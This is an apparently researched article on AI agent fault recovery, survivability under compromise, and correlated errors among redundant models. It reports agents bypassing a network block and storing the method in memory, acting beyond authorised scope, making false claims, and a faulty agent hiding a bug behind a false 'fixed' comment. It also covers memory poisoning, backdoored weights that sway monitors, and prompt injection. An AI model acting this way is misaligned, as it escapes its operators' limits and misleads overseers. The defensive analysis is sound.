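*Fault injection* means deliberately causing faults to see how a system responds. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models this way, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They divided each model's accuracy with faults by its accuracy without them, and most models scored close to the maximum of 1.

This seems to contradict the Cornell study, but the two tests differ in important ways. Rabanser and colleagues' robustness score counts only success, so an agent that gets around a failure by improper means counts as robust. Their faults were also much milder. The injector selects 20% of calls, but then retries each one up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent therefore sees a fault in only

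0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

or about 2% of its calls. An agent that makes 20 calls would see at least one fault in about a third of its runs, and repeating the call would usually work. In the Cornell study, a missing file stayed missing.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), an earlier benchmark, shows how scoring only the result can hide a safe response. It tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old models. The agents completed 98.75% of tasks with timeouts but 93.75% with rate limits, partly because they abandoned rate-limited tasks. Abandoning a task lowers the completion score, but it may be better than evading the limit.

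Agents do worse when a fault is hard to see. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini and models from the Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama families. For the four faults in which a tool failed to run properly, agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests. For the four in which the tool returned bad data, they passed an average of 4.2 to 5.2. An agent cannot switch to a degraded mode in response to a fault it has not noticed.

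Recovery can also cause damage. If a payment service pays a $200 refund but its confirmation gets lost, an agent that sees only an error may pay again. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined 143 cases in which a change had at least partly gone through before the agent tried to recover. In 30 of them, the agent then took a harmful action: 20 duplicates, four destructive changes and six wrong entries. Most of the cases come from older or smaller models, and gpt-oss-20b alone accounts for 77. Some of the wrong entries may have been ordinary planning mistakes.

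An agent can notice a mistake and still fail to fix it. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents doing software tasks recovered from their first mistake 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed it. In computer-use tasks, they recovered 18% of the time when they had noticed it and 16% when they had not. A plan that depends on agents watching for errors and correcting themselves therefore relies on a skill that these agents mostly lacked.

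Tests of newer models show persistence too. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested agents, including ones based on the GPT-5.6 family and Grok 4.5, in an environment with tightly restricted permissions. About a third of the trials hit at least one restriction. Trials that hit a network block averaged 10.5 refused requests, compared with 1.4 for trials that lacked a privilege. Five tasks produced half of the refusals, so the average is a poor guide to a typical task. Repeated requests are not necessarily unsafe, and the restrictions held in this test.

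There is little evidence of how AI agents behave in everyday use when something breaks. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) reviewed public reports on 50 agent harnesses and runtimes. Some research systems demonstrate a recovery guarantee on a benchmark, but none reports one in real operation, and hardly any harness measures its own recovery.

### Why agents work around obstacles

Jha and colleagues suggest that developers have optimized agents to be helpful and finish tasks without sufficiently constraining how they recover from errors. An agent rewarded mainly for finishing tasks would treat a refused permission as another problem to solve, so stronger models would find more workarounds. Five of the 13 behaviors, including web reconnaissance and getting around remote access controls, did become steadily more common in newer and larger GPT models.

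The Claude pilot provides some support. Claude Code's /goal mode keeps the agent working until it reaches a goal set by the user. The grader recorded 52 medium- or high-severity behaviors with this mode on, compared with 39 without it. In one run, the agent was looking for a dataset that did not exist and stopped at what it correctly identified as a network block. The mode prompted it to continue, and it then bypassed the block and saved instructions for doing so in its project memory, where a later session could find them.

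But this shows the effect of pressure to finish during a run, while the proposed cause lies in training. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, rewarding one only for finishing tasks and the other for stopping when a task is impossible, and then give both the same errors. Jha and colleagues did not run such an experiment.

Agents may also overstep because nobody has told them where the limits are. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested three coding agents on 128 requests each. Claude Code made changes outside the intended scope on 13 requests, Codex on 54 and Qwen Code on 24. When each request included a statement of what it authorized, the number fell to zero for all three.

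That result may overstate what the agents understand. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a scope statement lets agents match text instead of working out the boundary themselves. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that removing the statement in that benchmark raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. If agents only match text, a scope statement helps only in situations its writer foresaw, and errors often create situations that nobody foresaw. A general rule such as "contact nobody outside the company" would work better in those situations than a list of permitted files.

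Agents can also overreach without encountering an error, so errors alone can't explain the behavior. *SNARE* (2026) tested four coding agents with five models and found unauthorized actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks. Its scenarios adapt to draw out this behavior, so the figure is not the rate in everyday use.

The harness also affects how agents behave. When GPT-5 ran in all four harnesses, HAL accounted for 57.8% of the attempts to contact third parties, and Codex accounted for 85.5% of the false claims. Since the model was the same, its training cannot explain these differences.

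Newer models do not always behave worse, and the tools they are given may explain why. In Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tasks, the newest models broke the fewest rules, although incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Those agents had a fixed set of tools for looking up and changing bookings, whereas many of the Cornell agents had a command line and the open internet. Pressure to finish and unclear limits can make an agent look for a way around an error, but it can only use workarounds that its tools and credentials allow.

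## Surviving when part of the system is compromised

The agents in the Cornell study did damage without being attacked. An attacker who takes over an agent gets the same tools and credentials, and has a plan for using them. Survivability concerns what the rest of the system can still do after a takeover.

### Keeping the mission going

The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, developed one definition of survivability in the late 1990s. *A Case Study in Survivable Network System Analysis* (Ellison, Linger and colleagues, 1998) describes it as the ability to fulfill a mission on time despite attacks, failures or accidents. Survivability depends on three capabilities. *Resistance* repels attacks. *Recognition* detects attacks as they happen and works out how far the damage extends. *Recovery* limits the damage and keeps essential services running during the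 attack, and restores full service afterward.

A survivable system must fulfill its mission even if it loses any single component. *Survivable Network Analysis Method* (Mead, Ellison and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a financial system that shuts down for 12 hours. On an ordinary day that is a failure, but if a hurricane has cut power across the region, the system has still fulfilled its mission, provided that its data stay intact and confidential and essential services resume afterward.

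The 1998 case study applies this to Sentinel, software for managing mental health treatment. Sentinel had six main uses, including writing treatment plans, changing medication and assigning staff. The analysts and the developers judged that only viewing a treatment plan was essential, because a doctor may need to see one immediately in an emergency. The other five uses could wait for hours or days. The only essential asset was the treatment plans, which had to stay accurate and confidential.

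In one attack they considered, an intruder swaps the patient identities on two valid plans. The software would keep running and loading plans, but a doctor would see another patient's medication. A monitor that only checked whether Sentinel was online would not detect the swap.

For the support company, the essential service might be connecting customers who have urgent problems with someone who can help. The essential asset would be the customer records. Routine questions and most refunds can wait a day. Deciding what is essential is more a business decision than a technical one, and it makes the engineers' job much smaller because they no longer have to keep everything running during an attack.

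Mead and colleagues add that the immediate response cannot depend on knowing the cause. If the agent requests fifty customers' records for one email, the software should stop the request whether an attack or a bug caused it.

### A specification that a system can fail

The phrase "on time" does not specify how late is too late. Knight and Sullivan (2000), in *On the Definition of Survivability*, argued that reliability and availability are insufficient for critical systems because neither includes degraded service as an explicit requirement. They asked for a precise statement of which forms of degraded service are acceptable, when each is most useful, and for what fraction of the time. Knight, Strunk and Sullivan (2003) developed this into the basis for a rigorous definition of survivability.

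Their specification works like a graph in which each node is an acceptable level of service and each edge is a permitted move between levels. Each level has a value to users, which depends on the circumstances, and a limit on how often the system may use it. A system is survivable if it meets this specification.

The four modes from the support company's plan can serve as the nodes. The values and limits below are illustrative.

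| Level of service | Value when everything works | Value when the fraud check is down | Value when the agent is hijacked | Share of a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | 10 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | At least 97% |
| Drafts only | 6 | 6 | Unacceptable | At most 2% (about 14 hours) |
| Read only | 3 | 3 | Unacceptable | At most 0.7% (about 5 hours) |
| Hand over to staff | 2 | 2 | 2 | At most 0.3% (about 2 hours) |

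In each column, the system should use the acceptable level with the highest value. If it spends ten hours of the month in the lowest mode, it fails the specification, even if no customer record leaked. Under the CERT definition, people could argue about whether ten hours was timely.

The limits are requirements, though, rather than forecasts. Engineers can estimate how often a disk will fail from the record of similar disks, but they can't estimate attacks the same way, because an attacker decides how often to attack. While an attacker secretly controls the agent, the log still shows full service, even though what the agent is doing isn't one of the listed services, so the monthly figures could look excellent during a serious compromise. The table is usable only if the system can detect which column applies, and the attacker has good reason to hide that.

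### What an attacker changes

Graceful degradation and survivability both depend on planned lower levels of service. Survivability is harder because an attacker chooses which part fails, when it fails and what it appears to be.

Suppose the company's system has 20 components, and one of them stores the credential that opens the customer database. If a component breaks at random, the chance that it is this one is 1 in 20. An attacker who knows the system will target it, and can wait until Friday evening, when one person is on duty. Neumann (2000), in *Practical Architectures for Survivable Systems and Networks*, calls survivability a weak-link phenomenon because an attacker can defeat it in many ways and needs only one.

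Unlike the elevator's failed dispatcher, a compromised part can keep sending plausible messages. In *Making Real-time Systems Survive Malicious Attacks*, Pal, Loyall and colleagues point out that it may not need to send false ones, because delaying a radar track can be as disruptive as falsifying it, and easier. They conclude that every strong assumption a system makes about its surroundings gives an attacker something to break.

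Attackers can also exploit the defenses themselves. Mead and colleagues note that the threat of an attack can do as much harm as an attack if the system cuts back its own service in response. Under the limits above, someone could violate the specification without accessing any records, by sending enough suspicious emails to keep the support desk in its lowest mode for three hours. Making the trigger less sensitive would give a real thief more time, so the company would do better to improve the lowest mode until customers can tolerate it for a day.

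No system survives everything, so Neumann insists that a claim of survivability must name the adversities it covers. A useful claim for the support company might be that the essential service survives one hijacked agent and the loss of the fraud check, but not the theft of an administrator's account.

### DARPA's attempt to build a survivable system

*Effective Monitoring of a Survivable Distributed Networked Information System* (Rubel, Atighetchi and colleagues, 2008) describes a challenge that DARPA, the US military's research agency, set researchers in 2002. They had to take an existing information system and show that it could survive unconstrained attack by a *red team* (a group that attacks a system to test it) with the abilities of a nation-state.

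The resulting project, DPASA, took two and a half years, $11 million and about 25 people, as Sanders (2007), in *Probabilistic Validation of Computer System Security*, records. It protected a military system in which programs publish, subscribe to and search for information. The requirements included:

- providing 100% of critical functions under sustained attack by a red team that had three months to plan
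- keeping 95% of attacks from achieving their objectives for 12 hours
- detecting 95% of large-scale attacks within 10 minutes and 99% within four hours, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

The designers split the core of the system into four quadrants built on different operating systems, so that one flaw would be less likely to compromise all four. They also divided the core into three zones. Outside traffic first reached the *crumple zone*, where proxy programs inspected it and limited its rate. The *operations zone* held the servers that handled publications and searches, and the *executive zone* held the programs that managed the defense. Special network cards enforced rules about which computers could communicate. When the system detected an intrusion, it could restart a process, reboot a computer or cut it off permanently.

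A University of Illinois team led the validation and modeled the effects of attacks instead of trying to list every attack in advance. The model included the average time an attacker would need to discover a vulnerability, the time to exploit it, and the chance that it also existed elsewhere. If the attacker had compromised the sensors on a computer, the model set the chance of detection there to zero. Likewise, if an AI agent reports on its own behavior, a model of the system should assume that those reports will detect nothing once the agent is compromised.

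In one set of simulations, programs successfully published between 52% and 94% of their messages, depending on the design and type of attack. Isolating processes from one another within a computer made a large difference. A design with one operating system and isolated processes did better than one with four operating systems and no such isolation. Even the best result was below 100%, so if every publication counts as critical, the simulations did not show that the design met the first requirement.

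The result also depended on assumptions, including that there were no malicious insiders and that a hard-wired isolation switch never failed. Sanders answered "Unknown ???" to the question of how accurately such a model can estimate absolute survivability.

In a second phase, the team worked backward from seven attacker goals, such as preventing a publication or reading confidential data. It found 216 minimal attacks, sets of steps in which every step is necessary, including 54 that would prevent a publication and eight that would defeat confidentiality. An attacker needs only one workable route, so the lower count does not show that confidentiality was safer.

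Chong, Pal and colleagues report in *Survivability Architecture of a Mission Critical System* that the designers tested the system internally before an outside red team attacked it. In their paper on real-time systems, Pal and colleagues write that the system withstood several hours of attacks by sophisticated red teams, who knew it fully and often had inside access. That access made the test harder in one respect than the model, which assumed no insiders.

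The evidence is encouraging but thin. Pal and several of his co-authors helped build the system, and their source for the result is a DARPA weekly activity report. They do not give the number of attacks, how much service was lost, or whether the system met the 95% and 12-hour targets. There is therefore much better support for the claim that the system survived for hours than for the claim that it met its requirements.

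DPASA's engineers could also specify proper operation exactly, because an authorized message either arrived intact and on time or did not. Agent designers lack this advantage, because a support agent's reply can be well written and on time and still serve an attacker.

### The parts of an agent system

An agent system has parts that the DPASA engineers did not have to consider. The table gives a rough judgment of what the rest of the system can do when an attacker controls each one.

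| Compromised part | Can the rest notice? | Can the rest isolate it? | Can the rest restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window (the text the model is working from) | Sometimes, if an action does not fit the task | Yes, by ending the session | Yes, by starting again without the hostile text |
| Memory (notes kept between sessions) | Often not, because planted notes can look ordinary | Yes, by running without memory | Partly, because later notes may repeat the planted one |
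| Tool server (a program that runs tools for the agent) | Yes, if a second source can confirm its answers | Yes, by cutting its connection and revoking its keys | Yes, but records it changed need separate repair |
| Sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts) | Sometimes, from its messages and actions | Yes, by stopping it | Yes, if its replacement starts clean |
| Model weights (the numbers that determine the model's behavior) | Yes for a changed file; rarely for a flaw from training | Only by doing without the model | Yes for a changed file; no if every copy has the flaw |
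| Operator's account | Sometimes, if the account cannot edit the logs | Yes, if someone else can suspend it | Slowly, because every setting it changed is suspect |

The context window is the easiest part to restore, but if the hostile email is still in the inbox, a fresh copy of the agent will read it and may be compromised again. The software has to quarantine the email before restarting the agent.

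An attacker who controls the tool server can report a successful payment as failed, causing the same duplicate refunds that a lost confirmation causes by accident. The company can catch this by checking the server's report against the bank's own record, but not by querying the server again, because the attacker controls that answer too.

The operator's account may be the most dangerous part in the table, because whoever controls it might be able to raise the refund cap, switch off the log and delete the backups. Recovering it depends on a second person with a separate account, and on logs and backups that the operator's account cannot change.

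### Poisoned memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions. *Memory poisoning* means planting a false or malicious note among these notes. The attack can outlast the session in which the note was planted, so ending that session is not enough to stop it.

The *MemPoison* (2026) benchmark tested ten agents, which completed between 91% and 97% of tasks correctly with clean memory. With poisoned memory and no defense, between 55% and 67% of their responses shifted toward the attacker's target. A shifted response is not always a harmful action, but a company that tests its agent only on ordinary work could see accuracy above 90% and miss this vulnerability. Notes from other agents or from tools caused more corruption than notes from users.

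Some early demonstrations are less alarming than they sound. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that the Zombie Agents attack, which works through malicious web pages, needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times. Software that removes duplicates would stop that. But the paper also describes defenses against memory poisoning as an emerging area with little dedicated work.

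MemLineage signs each note cryptographically, so it can detect a note that someone added to the database without authorization. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) explains that it cannot detect a malicious rule that the agent read in a document and saved in the normal way. The signature on such a note is valid because the agent did write it, but a signature that verifies a note's origin doesn't verify that the content is true.

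Another approach tries to repair the memory directly. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang et al., 2026) proposes DREAM, a method that slightly disturbs stored memories and looks for unusual activation patterns. It then suppresses the suspicious memories and reinforces the rest. In the paper's tests against backdoor poisoning, in which a planted memory stays dormant until a trigger activates it, DREAM reduced attack success rates by more than 95% and the agents remained useful.

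This is a strong result for that kind of attack. If an attack worked 60% of the time before, a 95% reduction would leave it working 3% of the time. But a false refund rule written in ordinary business language may not produce an unusual pattern. Suppressing a memory also doesn't undo what the agent has already done because of it.

Restoring an old backup is more reliable than deleting only the planted note, but it also loses good notes. Suppose the support agent saves a planted note on Monday and staff discover it on Friday, after the agent has written 400 more. Restoring Sunday's backup deletes all 400 along with the planted note. Deleting only the planted note leaves any later notes that repeat it.

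The company could do better by recording which notes were in the agent's context each time it wrote a new one. If the planted note, or a note written under its influence, was present for 60 of the 400, staff can delete those 60 and the planted note and keep the other 340. This works only if the record is complete and the agent cannot alter it. It works less well the more notes the agent reads at once, because more of its later notes become suspect.

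*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents that aggressively save and retrieve notes perform better on long tasks but also give attackers more opportunities. Existing defenses against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning, so a company cannot assume that a filter on incoming email also protects the agent's notes.

### Compromised sub-agents

An agent may start sub-agents to handle parts of a job. Software can easily stop a suspicious sub-agent and start a new one, but this may not remove the compromise. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) shows in real agent frameworks that sub-agents can inherit malicious instructions through their parent's memory. If the parent is compromised, every replacement may start out compromised too.

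The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) concludes that the network structure, routing rules and shared memory connecting agents determine how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain. It also finds that damage is much harder to undo in a multi-agent system than with a single agent. For example, if five sub-agents write to one shared notebook and one is hijacked, the other four can still read its notes after it is stopped.

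Repair has to begin with the source of the problem, because restoring an agent that was compromised by a hostile message does little good if its neighbor sends the message again. *PropGuard* (2026) uses a language model to assess whether each suspicious agent is compromised and whether the problem came from the agent itself, a message or a tool. It bases this diagnosis on the agent's response, incoming messages, memory and tool results, then uses it to restore the agent.

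*PropGuard*'s diagnosis can still fail. It treats pushing an answer without evidence as one sign that an agent is compromised, but a careful attacker can invent evidence. The diagnosing model also reads the same hostile messages as the agents it examines, so those messages could mislead it too.

A system can also restore its parts on a schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Platania, Obenshain and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a Practical Survivable Intrusion Tolerant Replication System*, call this *proactive recovery* and combine it with differing copies of the software, so that an attacker has to break several within a limited time. A support company could do something similar cheaply by discarding each sub-agent after one email. The new sub-agent should receive the customer's request and a fixed set of instructions, but not the parent's memory. This would remove a hidden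 compromise within minutes, but it would not fix a poisoned shared notebook or recover a record that had already left the company.

### When every component relies on the compromised model

All of these repairs need some part of the system that the attacker does not control. Suppose the support agent, its sub-agents and their monitor all use the same model, and someone has tampered with its weights so that a certain phrase makes it follow the sender's instructions. If the malicious email contains that phrase, the agent does what the email says, and the monitor may approve the action because it has read the phrase too. Restarting any of them reloads the same tampered model.

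Comparing the model file with a verified copy would reveal the tampering, if the company keeps such a copy and the checking program does not depend on the model. The comparison would not reveal a flaw that came from training, because the verified copy would have it too. In that case, the company needs a different model or a way to work without one. A different model may share the flaw, so the company needs separate evidence that the two models are not prone to common-cause failure.

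Without a trustworthy model, recognition and recovery depend on ordinary software and people. The fixed program from the lowest mode can still acknowledge emails and queue them for staff. But in the company's original set-up, everything uses one service credential, so revoking it to stop the agent would also stop the fixed program. The fixed program needs its own credential that lets it send acknowledgments and add to the queue but not open customer records.

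Whether the company survives then depends on which services it defined as essential. If 120 emails arrive each hour and staff can answer only 20 without AI, the company cannot answer everyone. But if 12 of those emails are urgent and customers can mark them on a simple form, staff can answer all 12 and eight others. The essential service survives, at least until customers learn to mark ordinary emails as urgent and staff receive more than 20 marked emails an hour.

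Some systems have no such fallback because the model itself provides the essential service. For example, if an AI interpreter is compromised in a hospital where nobody speaks the patient's language, no other software can keep the service going. The system can stop safely and call a human interpreter, but by the strict definition it survives only if that interpreter is available in time.

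## Redundant models and failures they share

Switching to a second model, or running several and comparing their answers, helps only if the models do not all fail at once. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several components fail together for the same reason. Even a rare shared cause can undo most of the benefit of redundancy.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose five models each judge whether a refund request is genuine, and software follows the majority. Each model is wrong 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, so one model's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is wrong when at least three models are:

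10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

If five models answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time independently of the others, a majority vote is wrong only when at least three models are wrong. The probability of this is 10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵, where 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four models are wrong. Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to about 0.86%.

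Now suppose a fifth of each model's errors come from something that misleads all five, such as a confusing sentence in the refund policy. All five are then wrong on the same 2% of requests. On the rest, each is independently wrong 8% of the time, so its total error rate is still about 10%. The majority is now wrong on about 2.4% of requests, and the shared cause accounts for 2.0 of those percentage points.

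| Number of voters | Wrong majority, all errors independent | Wrong majority, a fifth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 2.4% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.0% |

Increasing the number of voters from five to nine reduces the harm from independent errors almost tenfold, but adding more voters never brings the figures in the last column below 2%.

### Voters that lie

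Counting votes also relies on every server receiving the same votes. A compromised server can send different votes to different servers, which is an example of a *Byzantine fault*, meaning arbitrary and possibly malicious behavior.

Suppose servers A, B and C control a circuit breaker. A sends B an order to open it and sends C an order to close it. When B and C exchange the orders they received, C reports "close", but B can't tell whether A sent conflicting orders or C misreported its order. With a fourth server, D, each of the three receivers can compare the order it got from A with the two orders the others report. If only one of the four servers is faulty in this way, the working receivers reach the same decision by taking the majority.

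Under the standard assumptions, and without signed messages, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement when *f* of them may be traitors, so it needs four members for one traitor and seven for two. Unforgeable signatures would let members prove that another member gave conflicting orders, so a smaller group can be enough if messages always arrive within a known time.

If delays are unpredictable, a group still needs 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* compromised ones, even with signatures, because a silent member may be compromised or just slow. A group of four must be able to act on three replies. If one is false, the other two outvote it. A group of three would have to act on two replies, and if one were false, the other could not outvote it.

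Byzantine agreement ensures that honest members make the same decision, but that decision can still be bad. A group of four models can tolerate only one faulty member, so the guarantee no longer holds if an email requesting a fraudulent refund fools two of them. If the email fools all four, they will agree to issue the refund.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Hardware redundancy works well because physical parts tend to wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that the same conclusion does not follow for software, where the faults are in the design. Every copy of a program has the same mistakes. N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, is meant to avoid this by having separate teams write programs from one specification and taking a vote among their outputs.

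*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

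Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs failed independently, only 127 joint failures would be expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some students independently made the same mistake. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people go wrong in the same places. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they didn't claim that it never works.

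In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They tried 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again in geometry. Many programs calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Programs written by different companies' agents and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

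Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three, averaged over all 17,296 possible groups. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit of voting, because one very unreliable program accounts for more than half of all the individual failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. About 68% of the groups never failed. The others failed on about 416 inputs each, and the worst group on 419, which is what we would expect if two of the three members usually shared the same mistake.

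Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot settle whether failures are independent in the most critical systems. Suppose two programs each fail on one in 100,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in 10 billion. Even if joint failures were a thousand times more common, a million tests would probably not reveal any.

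### Shared errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. But more accurate models are also wrong less often, so they do not necessarily fail together more often overall.

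Correlation can be converted into a number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses the formula

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had *φ* = 0.391, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

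All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. But the task was to judge how two sentences relate, and an answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, so some of those items may not have a clear answer.

A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often outvoted it. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting because the researchers could identify the best model only after grading the answers. A company that doesn't know which model is best for its work may still gain from a vote.

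No voting rule can help when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics test, although their pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. Comparing models two at a time can therefore understate how often they all fail. The result is based on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

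For two checkers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that both accept:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that each checker accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each checker accepts 10% of fraudulent refunds, both accept 1% when their errors are independent and 4.2% when *ρ* is 0.36. Lowering *ρ* to 0.26 reduces the 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each checker's error rate while leaving *ρ* at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%.

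Gorbett and colleagues measured those two values of *ρ* for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. They tested 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activity. Mixing families made little difference to the errors that matter, in which both models accept a false claim. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse (8.9%, compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs).

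Measuring how different the models are is better than counting brands. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed pairs of models' answers to unrelated prompts. If two answers compress much better together than separately, the models probably write in similar ways. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but the method is easy to apply because it requires no access to the models' internals.

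### Diverse copies and scheduled restarts

Attackers look for shared flaws. If four servers run identical software, an attack that works on one works on all of them, so having 3*f* + 1 copies is no protection. DPASA's designers used several operating systems for this reason, but the choice of operating systems is limited.

Platania and colleagues instead use a compiler that randomly rearranges each copy of a program without changing what it does. An attack that depends on the program's exact layout should then work on only one copy, so an attacker needs *f* + 1 different attacks to defeat the system. An attacker may find them given enough time, so the system also needs the scheduled restarts described earlier. It reboots the copies in turn from a read-only disc, and each returns with new keys and a new random layout.

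A copy that is restarting can't vote. To tolerate *f* compromised copies while *k* others are restarting or otherwise unavailable, the system needs 3*f* + 2*k* + 1 copies, or six when *f* and *k* are both 1. In the team's model, such a system could run for 30 years with 95% confidence, even if each restart involved copying a terabyte of data. This estimate depends on how hard it is to break a single copy, which is difficult to know.

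The Johns Hopkins University group behind this work also built Spire, a control system for power grids. *Deploying Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid* (Babay, Schultz and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2017 test in which a red team from Sandia National Laboratories attacked Spire and a commercial system. Starting from the simulated company's office network, the red team reached a controller for power equipment in the commercial system within a few hours, then took over the controller.

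The same team's attacks on Spire failed from the office network, and failed again after the organizers moved the team onto Spire's own network. On the third day the organizers gave the team access to one of Spire's four copies, and eventually the source code and full administrator rights on that machine, but the team still could not disrupt the system.

This is good evidence for the whole design, but weaker evidence for its individual parts. Babay and colleagues attribute the failure of the early attacks largely to encryption and a locked-down network rather than to voting. The four copies had no automatic restarts, and the red team never controlled two at once, a situation the design does not claim to survive. A version with six copies and scheduled restarts ran for six days in a power plant in 2018, but no red team attacked it there.

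Platania and colleagues also point out that diversity and restarts don't help against flaws such as SQL injection, where an attacker puts database commands in ordinary input. Prompt injection is similar, because neither rearranging the software around a language model nor restarting it changes how the model reads an email.

### Teams with a faulty member

Teams of agents usually divide work instead of repeating it, so there may be no other agents to outvote a faulty one. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models, by making one agent in each system introduce subtle errors.

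Performance fell by an average of 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where a higher-level agent sees several agents' answers. It fell by 10.5% in flat systems, where agents talk as equals, and by 23.7% in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next. There were only two systems of each type, so other design differences may explain part of the gap.

Huang and colleagues then told agents to challenge one another's work and added an inspector that checked and corrected every message. In one linear system, a faulty agent had reduced the share of programming problems solved from 76.2% to 43.3%, and the two changes together raised it back to 75.0%. An honest reviewer can repair a lot of damage when the task has a right answer.

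A faulty agent can fool reviewers with a false comment. In one example, the agent left a bug in its code and added a comment saying it had fixed the bug. All six systems accepted the code, although they caught the bug when the comment was absent.

### When every member does its job

A team can also fail when none of its members is faulty. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents across 12 tasks, but followed ethical guidelines less well. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

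In one experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The test data made it impossible to do both. Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

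The share of sepsis cases caught was lower for teams of one manager and eight coders than for a single agent. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points with two weaker models. More capable models did not consistently show larger gaps, though. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

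Srinivasan and colleagues propose that the cause is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each agent takes care of its own part and none takes care of the whole. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it if they did notice. Differences in these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The evidence was much weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of five models.

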